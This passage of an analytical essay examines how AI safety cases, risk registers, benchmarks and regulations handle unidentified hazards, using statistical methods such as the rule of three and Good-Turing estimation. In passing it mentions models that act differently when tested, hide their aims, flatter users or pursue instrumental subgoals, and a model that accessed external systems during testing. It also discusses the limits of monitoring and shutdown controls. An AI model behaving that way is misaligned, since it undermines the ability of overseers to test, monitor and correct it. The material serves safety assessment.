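Experts should also revise their estimate of the total risk once they see the assessment, allowing for how much such assessments tend to miss. In one illustration, Everett and Dezfuli assume that the assessors have captured only about 30 percent of it. Successful missions are evidence too. If the total chance of failure were 30 percent, ten successes in a row would happen only about 3 percent of the time, so such a run would be a good reason to lower the estimate. It would have little effect on a conventional assessment, which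 leaves out unknown causes.

The method doesn't work when there are no similar systems to learn from. Everett and Dezfuli don't think this is a serious limitation, because most engineered systems develop gradually from earlier ones. They also argue that people with no view about the total have no grounds even to suspect unknown causes. That goes too far, because past surprises can give people reason to suspect them even when they can't estimate the total.

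Suppose two people agree that known causes give an AI system a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. One puts the total at 30 percent and the other at 11. The formula gives the first a 22 percent chance of catastrophe from unknown causes and the second about 1 percent, but they can't use it to settle who is right. Everett and Dezfuli recommend that people without good information start from a neutral assumption and update it as evidence arrives. For a catastrophe, almost no such evidence can arrive in time, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the starting assumption. The method is much more promising for common failures, such as agents that delete customers' files, because companies could count them.

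### Looking for holes in an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues apply a method called Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Whoever writes the safety case first argues that the system is safe, then looks for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

A defeater is a specific reason for doubting a step in a safety case. If the firm learned that its agent had paid a fake invoice last week, that would contradict the claim (a rebutting defeater). If one employee had written all 500 fakes in the same style, the evidence would be weaker than it looked (an undermining defeater). If the fakes all came from unknown companies, while real fraudsters pose as existing suppliers, the test might be good but have little to do with the claim (an undercutting defeater).

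The main example in Barrett and colleagues is an argument that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Nobody can test a model's ability to carry out an attack that nobody has imagined, so the argument depends on a quick response. The developer's staff would notice a new kind of attack within a day, revise the safety case, and take the model offline within seven days. The argument's next step is that, because no earlier new kind of attack has cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its discovery, one that used AI wouldn't either.

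Barrett and colleagues invented these details for illustration and don't claim that the argument is strong. Attackers try hard to avoid detection, and a company may hesitate to switch off a profitable product. The step about costs also depends on a reference class of attacks that people carried out without such a model.

They then give the three parts of the response invented confidence levels of 60, 90 and 80 percent. If the parts are independent and everything else is certain, confidence in the whole response is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 43 percent. This fragment of the safety case has seven components, counting the supporting assumptions. To be 95 percent confident in it, the developer would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A complete safety case would have many more components. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13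 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence, and only one had a positive view.

Barrett and colleagues used one small language model to simulate a panel of 50 experts, who estimated how likely each doubt was to be justified. The panel's estimate was 67 percent for the doubt about developers' incentives to shut a system down. Repeated runs produced similar answers, but all 50 simulated experts share the blind spots of the one model. The panel also considered only doubts that people had already written down, so it could not have revealed a missing one.

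Barrett and colleagues notice a deeper problem with relying on monitoring. The developer monitors for new kinds of attack because it can't predict them. But it also can't be sure its monitoring would detect them, and it can't estimate the remaining risk because it doesn't know what they would be like. Barrett and colleagues tentatively suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand harm whatever its cause. The £5,000 account is a small example. Damage is much harder to limit once criminals have copied a model's weights.

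### What can a run of clean tests show?

Unlike a list of hazards, a test can reveal a failure that nobody had thought of. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. This is because a system that fails in a proportion *p* of cases has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing every test, and that chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. The firm's agent rejected all 500 fakes, so it probably accepts fewer than 0.6 percent of fakes like those.

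*Implementing an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Approach ...* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard that NASA is drafting for space missions. It gives "at least 95% probability of 99.9% reliability" as an example of the evidence a customer might ask for. By the rule of three, demonstrating that reliability takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure would raise the number to about 4,700. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need three million tests without a failure.

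The tests have to be independent. If the firm makes 3,000 test invoices by rewording 30 originals, it may learn little more than it would from 30 tests, which would only show that the failure rate is below 10 percent.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose the agent passes 3,000 varied tests, but 2 percent of the invoices it later receives are of a kind the tests left out, and it mishandles half of those. It will fail on 1 percent of all invoices, ten times the limit the tests seemed to establish. More tests of the old kinds would never reveal this. A cautious firm would assume that the agent fails on every untested kind, which raises the limit to about 2.1 percent. The firm could lower the limit by adding those kinds to its tests or sending such invoices to a person.

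Thieves make this worse because they look for kinds of input that haven't been tested and send only those. A model that recognises tests can also behave differently during them. When a developer releases a new version, the old tests are only indirect evidence about it, so strictly speaking the count of tests starts again.

### Safe by design, or safe because nothing went wrong?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for relying too heavily on tests of finished models. They argue that people trust an aircraft engine because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because planes don't crash in tests. Engineers do test how well an engine withstands a bird strike, but that is one step among many. AI researchers, by contrast, mostly argue that a model is safe to release because nobody has found anything dangerous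 in it. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer withdraws the system. It would cover decisions such as what data to train on and whether to use a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

This could help with unidentified hazards, because a good design can rule out a whole class of failures without anyone listing them. If the firm's agent has no way to pay into a new account, no message can trick it into doing so. But aircraft engineers know from physics and long experience which designs are safe, and nobody has comparable knowledge about training AI. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for AI.

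Their own illustration also has the completeness problem. Its main claim is that a system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but the supporting argument covers only two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that hides its real aims. Even if a developer controlled both perfectly, the main claim would follow only if nothing else could cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards safety cases that cover development. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

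In November, OpenAI introduced safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and one before its release. It also described layers of protection much like the nuclear regulator's. Researchers keep models in closed environments, staff closely monitor internal use, and further safeguards apply after release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The order works even if nobody understands what has gone wrong, but someone has to notice the problem first, and stopping the output that quickly does little good if noticing takes three weeks.

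### Does admitting ignorance change any decision?

Barrett and colleagues include a checklist for people who write safety cases. Several entries could help them find something new. One is to check whether the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible, and another gives the example of including a threat that nobody discusses in the literature. But one entry requires only that they have "acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable". Any team can write this, and it is true of every complex system, so including it in a safety case is no evidence that the system is safe or that its developers have been careful.

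Admitting that some hazards may be unidentified matters if it changes a decision. It does so when a project with a known risk of 1 in 300 misses the safety threshold because of NASA's allowance for unknown hazards, or when the firm gives its agent £5,000 instead of access to all its money. The checklist's example adds a plan to monitor for unforeseen risks. Such a plan can affect decisions if it states in advance what would make the developer stop and who has the authority to stop it.

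Unexpected incidents sometimes change companies' decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. Pausing after an incident is the kind of corrective action the nuclear regulator expects. A prior commitment to pause after any serious behaviour missing from the company's list of hazards would be more reassuring still, because it would make such an incident harder to explain away.

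A critic who rejects a safety case because "there could always be something else" could reject every safety case for the same reason. She should also say how large a margin, or how long a record, would satisfy her.

### Can people argue for safety without fooling themselves?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic objection to safety cases. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away the rest. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She thinks engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe. If she is right, writing a safety case could make engineers less likely to find a hazard that nobody has identified.

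In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what everyone already believes.

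Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased and, like Ord and colleagues, want somebody else to argue the other side. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm because the prosecutor is biased the other way. They want challengers inside and outside the company. In one case they cite, outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. Someone involved partly credited this to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

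This works well against bias but less well against ignorance. A court also has a judge and two sides with access to much the same evidence, whereas an AI developer usually knows far more about its model than any outsider does. Both sides can also be ignorant of the same thing, just as none of Lord Kelvin's critics could have told him about radioactivity before anyone had discovered it.

NASA's draft standard instead tackles the bias by requiring the builder to specify, at the start of each phase, what evidence it will produce. Dezfuli and colleagues explain that this stops the builder from later presenting whatever it happened to produce as what was needed. The customer then decides whether the evidence is good enough. However, the builder can still choose easy tests at the start.

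The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of making a case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and that his criticism applies to AI safety cases that don't do this. If so, the two sides agree about what developers should do and disagree mainly about what to call it.

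Outside reviews can also give some evidence of how complete a safety case is, if developers record how many serious hazards missing from the case each review finds. If four reviews by different teams each find several, a fifth will probably find more. If the last three found none, despite good access and a real incentive to find something, the developer has some reason to think its list of hazards is nearly complete, at least as far as present knowledge goes.

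## What can a risk register do about risks that are not on it?

If the firm whose AI agent pays its invoices had kept a risk register before the theft, the register would have listed fake invoices, wrong amounts and double payments, and named someone responsible for each. Staff would have spent their testing time on those three risks. Nobody would have been responsible for the risk of a thief sending new bank details.

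A list also affects how people judge what it leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery, and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several of the main causes removed. They should have attributed about 47 percent to "all other problems", which now included the missing causes, but they attributed only 14 percent. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

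An entry called "unknown risks" is worth adding to a register only if it makes someone search for missing risks, or set aside money or time in proportion to how much is probably missing. In many registers, such an entry would give the likelihood as "unknown", the impact as "high" and the planned measure as "monitor". This is a version of the catch-all hypothesis, and it is useless if nobody would act differently after deleting it. It may even do harm, because an auditor can accept it as proof that the firm has dealt with the problem.

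### Searching without a fixed list

Red teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its faults. Testers often work from a list, such as 200 ways of asking for a weapon recipe. In open-ended red teaming, they instead get time with the system and an instruction to find anything that should worry its developer.

The firm's own staff know which records the agent can change and what has nearly gone wrong before, but they also share the assumptions that produced the register. Outsiders can find risks that staff overlook. The trick with new bank details was an unknown unknown to the firm, but a fraud investigator with two days to make the agent lose money would probably have tried it early on, because criminals have long used it on human clerks.

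Open-ended testing depends heavily on what occurs to the testers. Wisakanto and colleagues, who criticise AI developers for assessing mainly the hazards that people often mention, propose a more systematic search. Assessors list what a system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings let it do and which parts of society it could affect, then look for hazards in the combinations. The firm could list what its agent can do (read email, edit supplier records and send payments) and whom it could harm (the firm, its suppliers and its staff). Pairing each action with each party gives nine questions, including how editing supplier records could harm the firm, which leads fairly directly to the thief.

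This method still starts from a list, but a list of the system's parts and surroundings is easier to complete than a list of everything that could go wrong. The method can miss a hazard that arises from something nobody thought to list, such as an ability the developers don't know the model has.

### What twelve companies have promised

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria. Risk identification counts for a quarter of the total score, and the search for unknown risks counts for a fifth of that, or 5 percent of the total. An internal search process counts for 70 percent of the unknown-risk score, and an external one counts for 30 percent.

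To earn full credit, a company has to commit to a dedicated process for finding unknown risks before release. It also has to say what time, access and expertise the searchers will have, and why these are enough. The searchers can look for new areas of risk or for new ways a familiar kind of harm could occur.

The table shows the results, along with the scores for a separate criterion on watching for new risks after release.

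| Company | Searching for unknown risks before release | Watching for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 5% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | 0% | 10% |
| Anthropic, xAI | 0% | 5% |
| Magic, Naver | 0% | 0% |

Even the best score before release is very low, since 10 percent on this scale means that a company barely acknowledges the subject in its framework. Amazon and G42 got their points for indicating that red teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA for saying that it might test for "emerging risks". Amazon's 10 percent added only half a percentage point to its overall score.

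The companies' median score was 25 percent for having an established system to track and monitor known risks, but zero for looking for unknown ones. Cohere's score after release was 25 percent, the average of 50 percent for having some process to identify new risks and zero for having a way to use what it found.

Companies deliberately left some hazards out of these frameworks. Cohere excluded the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly because studies of it were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Stelling and colleagues also report that OpenAI's and Meta's criteria for which risks to track include measurability. That criterion is sensible for deciding what to test, but a newly suspected hazard will usually fail it because nobody has had time to work out how to measure the hazard.

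A score of zero doesn't show that a company never searches. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so Anthropic got no credit for open-ended red teaming it had described in a 2022 research paper. They reasoned that a paper may describe a single experiment, while a framework commits a company to keep doing something. That is a fair way to judge what outsiders can hold a company to. The scores are also based on documents from 2025, and Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

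An early version of OpenAI's framework included a team for "identifying and adding new or nascent categories of risk" and said that its list was almost certainly incomplete. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored no longer had this commitment, but the early version shows that a company can write one.

### Two benchmarks out of 210

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) used the Rumsfeld matrix to sort 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. They classed 170 as testing known knowns, 33 known unknowns and five unknown knowns, and only two as addressing unknown unknowns.

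The small number is not very surprising, because most benchmarks use the same questions for every model, and someone has to think of a danger before writing a question about it. Such benchmarks therefore rarely reveal dangers that nobody has anticipated.

The two exceptions are also doubtful examples of their category. In one, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write large numbers of test questions. Yu and colleagues credit this work with discovering unanticipated behaviour, including models that flatter their users and models that pursue "instrumental subgoals", meaning aims, such as gaining resources, that help with almost any other aim. But writers on AI risk had predicted instrumental subgoals years earlier. The unexpected finding was that some of these behaviours grew stronger in larger models. The other exception, LLMArena, has models play games with and against one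 another, mainly to measure abilities such as planning and teamwork. Yu and colleagues classed WildTeaming, which collects new tricks from real conversations between users and chatbots, as testing known unknowns. It searches more openly than most benchmarks, but for a kind of failure that people already expect.

The categories are hard to apply because they combine whether the search was open-ended with whether anyone had foreseen what it found. Open-ended searches and narrow tests can both produce either familiar or unexpected results. Yu and colleagues checked each other's classifications and settled disagreements by discussion, but they describe their counts as trends, not precise measurements.

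Their other counts don't depend on what anyone had foreseen, and they are more useful. About 89 percent of the benchmarks use a fixed set of data, 68 percent test only single exchanges, and only 34 percent say which risks they leave out. A model could pass most of these tests and still behave badly an hour into a conversation. Someone filling in a risk register should therefore note beside each test score what the test didn't cover.

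### What the EU's code of practice requires

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice or by other adequate means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission would start enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026.

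Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers severe risks, a developer has to identify "systemic" risks in two ways. It must always assess a short list of specified risks, which includes help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and large-scale cyberattacks. It must also look for others, as follows:

1. The developer compiles a list of risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
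2. In doing so, it takes into account research, incident records, near misses, what it has learned from models already in use, and relevant information from the authorities.
3. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
4. It decides which of them are systemic, and then has to analyse those as well.

This goes well beyond what the twelve frameworks promised, because a developer can't stop at the specified risks. But the duty is limited, because a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. The developer makes the first judgement about both.

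The code also requires open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". But this requirement is part of the analysis of risks that the developer has already identified. A developer could run open-ended tests for surprising ways its model might help hackers, yet never run a test without a particular risk in mind. The results should still inform its next list of risks, and the code requires a review of the whole framework at least every 12 months. The code therefore makes developers more likely to notice a new hazard, but does not clearly require them to look for hazards beyond the risks they have already identified.

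Developers can also copy the right wording. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has released a sample framework, based mainly on the code, that anyone is free to use. The sample makes it easier for small companies to write a good framework, but it also makes the wording poor evidence that anyone is searching for unlisted risks. Better evidence would be a record of who searched, for how long, and what they added to the register.

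### How likely is the next incident to be of a new kind?

People can sometimes estimate how much a list is missing from how often its entries occur. The best-known method comes from Alan Turing, who devised it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimator says that the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past incidents whose kind has occurred exactly once:

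chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ total incidents

Suppose the company that built the invoice agent has sold it to many firms and logged 200 incidents. The incidents fall into 60 kinds, 30 of which have occurred only once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 30 ÷ 200, or 15 percent.

This is because 30 of the 200 incidents in the log are the only ones of their kind. If one incident were removed at random, there would be a 15 percent chance that its kind did not appear among the other 199. The next incident should have about the same chance of being a new kind.

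The algebra gives nearly the same answer. If a kind of incident makes up a share *p* of all incidents, the chance that it is absent from *n* incidents and then turns up next is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it turns up exactly once in *n* incidents is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second figure by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which nearly equals the first when *p* is small. Summing over all kinds gives the estimator, which doesn't require knowing what the missing kinds are or how many there are.

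The estimate has a margin of error. If another ten kinds have occurred exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95 percent range of about 8 to 22 percent. The estimate also doesn't measure harm. The missing incidents might all be trivial, and a disaster that happens once in a million incidents would hardly affect the figure.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones. If the company gives its agent a new ability, such as negotiating prices by email, the old log is little help in predicting what will go wrong. The company can check for this by using its earlier incidents to predict its later ones. If the first 150 implied that 15 percent of the next 50 would be of new kinds, the company should have seen seven or eight such incidents. If it saw 20, either the agent or the way people use it has probably changed, and the company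 shouldn't trust the new estimate of 15 percent either.

People can also get almost any estimate by changing the categories. If the company describes every incident in enough detail, all 200 are unique and the estimate is 100 percent. If it sorts them into "lost money" and "other", no kind has occurred only once and the estimate is zero. Choosing categories for AI risks is difficult. Yu and colleagues describe research in which prompts with the single label "violent wrongdoing" split into distinct groups, such as planning an attack and playing a role in a story. The company should set a rule before it counts anything, such as treating two incidents as the same kind if one repair would have prevented both. It should then have two people sort the log separately to see whether they agree.

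Categories are easier to define in software testing. In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed treating it like a search for new species. In fuzzing, a kind of software testing, one program feeds another a huge number of random inputs and records which parts of the code each input reaches. Each new path through the code counts as a species, so nobody has to decide what is new, and testers can use the number of paths seen only once to estimate whether more testing is likely to find anything. The estimates become less reliable when the testing program uses its discoveries to choose its next inputs, which is the same problem as a changing agent.

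AI researchers Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used the estimator in 2024 to show that, under certain conditions, a language model will make up some kinds of facts at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. An AI company could apply the same arithmetic to its incident log in an afternoon, but it would need more time to agree on how to categorize the incidents.

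Yu and colleagues used a less formal version of the idea to decide when to stop reading. After they had studied 160 benchmarks, further batches showed no new patterns, so they studied 50 more to make sure. By the rule of three, finding no new pattern in 50 benchmarks suggests that fewer than about 6 percent of similar benchmarks would show one. This assumes that the 50 were a fair sample and that the researchers would have recognised a new pattern.

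### Comparing two searches

A company with no incidents yet can compare two independent searches for hazards instead. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, and 12 hazards are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 percent. If it is equally good at finding hazards in general, its 30 discoveries are about 30 percent of the total, so there are about 100:

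total ≈ (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

The two teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different hazards, which leaves about 42 still to find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked fish are in a second catch.

The method usually gives too low an estimate because some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 hazards, and each team has an 80 percent chance of finding each of the 40 obvious ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of the 60 obscure ones. On average, each team finds 32 + 6 = 38, and about 26 of these are on both lists. The estimate is then (38 × 38) ÷ 26, or about 55. It will be even lower if the teams trained together or read the same papers. If the teams split the work between them, the estimate will be too high, because their lists will hardly overlap even if little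 is missing.

Software engineers have tested this method on real inspections, in which several people read the same document and list its defects. Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs applied it in the early 1990s. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues compared the estimates from several versions of the method with the actual number of defects in inspected documents. With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. Briand's team recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

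A company can treat the estimated number of missing hazards as a rough minimum if its teams worked separately on the whole system. An estimate of 42 is a good reason to keep searching, but an estimate of zero is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because there may be hazards that neither team could find.

### Unknown unsafe scenarios on the road

Carmakers have a standard, ISO 21448, that deals directly with unidentified dangers. The International Organization for Standardization published it in 2022, and it covers dangers that arise when no part of the car is broken. For example, an automatic braking system might mistake a picture of a child on the back of a van for a real child and stop suddenly on a motorway.

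The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are dangerous. Engineers often call the worst group "unknown unsafe", and they try to shrink it by searching for new scenarios through analysis, simulation and long drives on ordinary roads. When they find a dangerous scenario, they can change the car or restrict where it drives itself. They can't show that this group is empty, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, judged against a target they set beforehand.

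Testing self-driving cars on ordinary roads is useful because it counts accidents from any cause, even one nobody has listed. But Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. Even then, the result would apply only to similar roads, weather and software.

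AI developers could borrow the idea of setting a target in advance. A company might release its agent to 50 customers and widen the release only after 10,000 hours without a serious incident of a kind not on its register. This suits failures that people can survive and count, but not one that would be catastrophic the first time, since no developer could justify using the public to find out how often that happens.

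### Events that are not in an insurer's data

EU rules require insurers to value future claims at the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes. An insurer with 20 years of records has seen only some of those outcomes, so actuaries add an allowance for "events not in data".

Actuaries can calculate an allowance for events missing from their records by assuming that the records cover only part of the full range of outcomes. Suppose recorded claims averaged £100 million a year, and the actuary judges that the records represent the better 98 percent of years. If the worst 2 percent would cost £250 million each on average, the true average is 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 250 = £103 million. The insurer therefore adds 3 percent to the recorded average.

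Both the 2 percent and the £250 million are judgements, and an actuary who changed the second to £1 billion would get an allowance of 18 percent. But the calculation makes these judgements visible, so a regulator can ask why the actuary chose £250 million and compare the answer with other insurers' figures. The insurer also has to hold the extra money, so nobody can raise the allowance without limit just to look careful. Because the average includes good outcomes as well as bad ones, an actuary should also consider whether the records leave out unusually cheap years.

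An AI developer has far less history than an insurer, so its allowance for unlisted risks would depend even more on judgement. Like an insurer, it could still state a figure and act on it, for example by testing for longer, releasing more slowly or setting aside money for compensation.

### An entry that does some work

The table shows how the company with 200 logged incidents might fill in an entry for unidentified risk. Three of the 60 kinds of incident cost a customer more than £10,000 the first time they occurred, a fact not given in the earlier example.

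| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Incidents of a kind that is not on this register |
| Size | About 15 of the next 100 incidents (likely range 8 to 22), of which about one in 20 will cost a customer more than £10,000 |
| Basis | Good-Turing estimate from 200 incidents, 30 of a kind seen once; three of 60 kinds were costly when they first occurred |
| Owner | Head of operations, who can delay a release |
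| Work it pays for | Two weeks of open-ended testing before each release, half of it by outsiders; a £5,000 limit on each agent's account unless the customer opts out |
| Evidence that would enlarge it | 13 or more of the next 50 incidents are of new kinds; the company then doubles the testing and postpones new features |
| Evidence that would shrink it | Three or fewer of the next 50 incidents are of new kinds; the company then halves the testing |
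| Review date | 1 June 2027, or the day the company changes the model, if that is sooner |

On these figures, the company should expect about 0.75 costly surprises in its next 100 incidents, which makes at least one slightly more likely than not. This estimate is specific enough for the head of finance to dispute. If the true rate is 15 percent, the company should expect seven or eight new kinds of incident in the next 50, and chance alone would rarely set off either trigger. There is about a 3 percent chance of 13 or more new kinds and about a 5 percent chance of three or fewer.

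The company needs the early review because the old log is a poor guide to a new model. If it has records from earlier model changes, it can use the share of new kinds in the first few months after each change. If it has none, it should record the basis as "judgement" and name the person who made it.

The entry doesn't cover catastrophes, because a log of ordinary incidents contains none, and multiplying its figures won't produce a rate for them. A company whose models could cause a catastrophe needs a separate entry. The size of that entry would be mostly a matter of judgement, and evidence for revising it would have to come from near misses and tests, such as a model getting around a restriction in a way nobody had listed.
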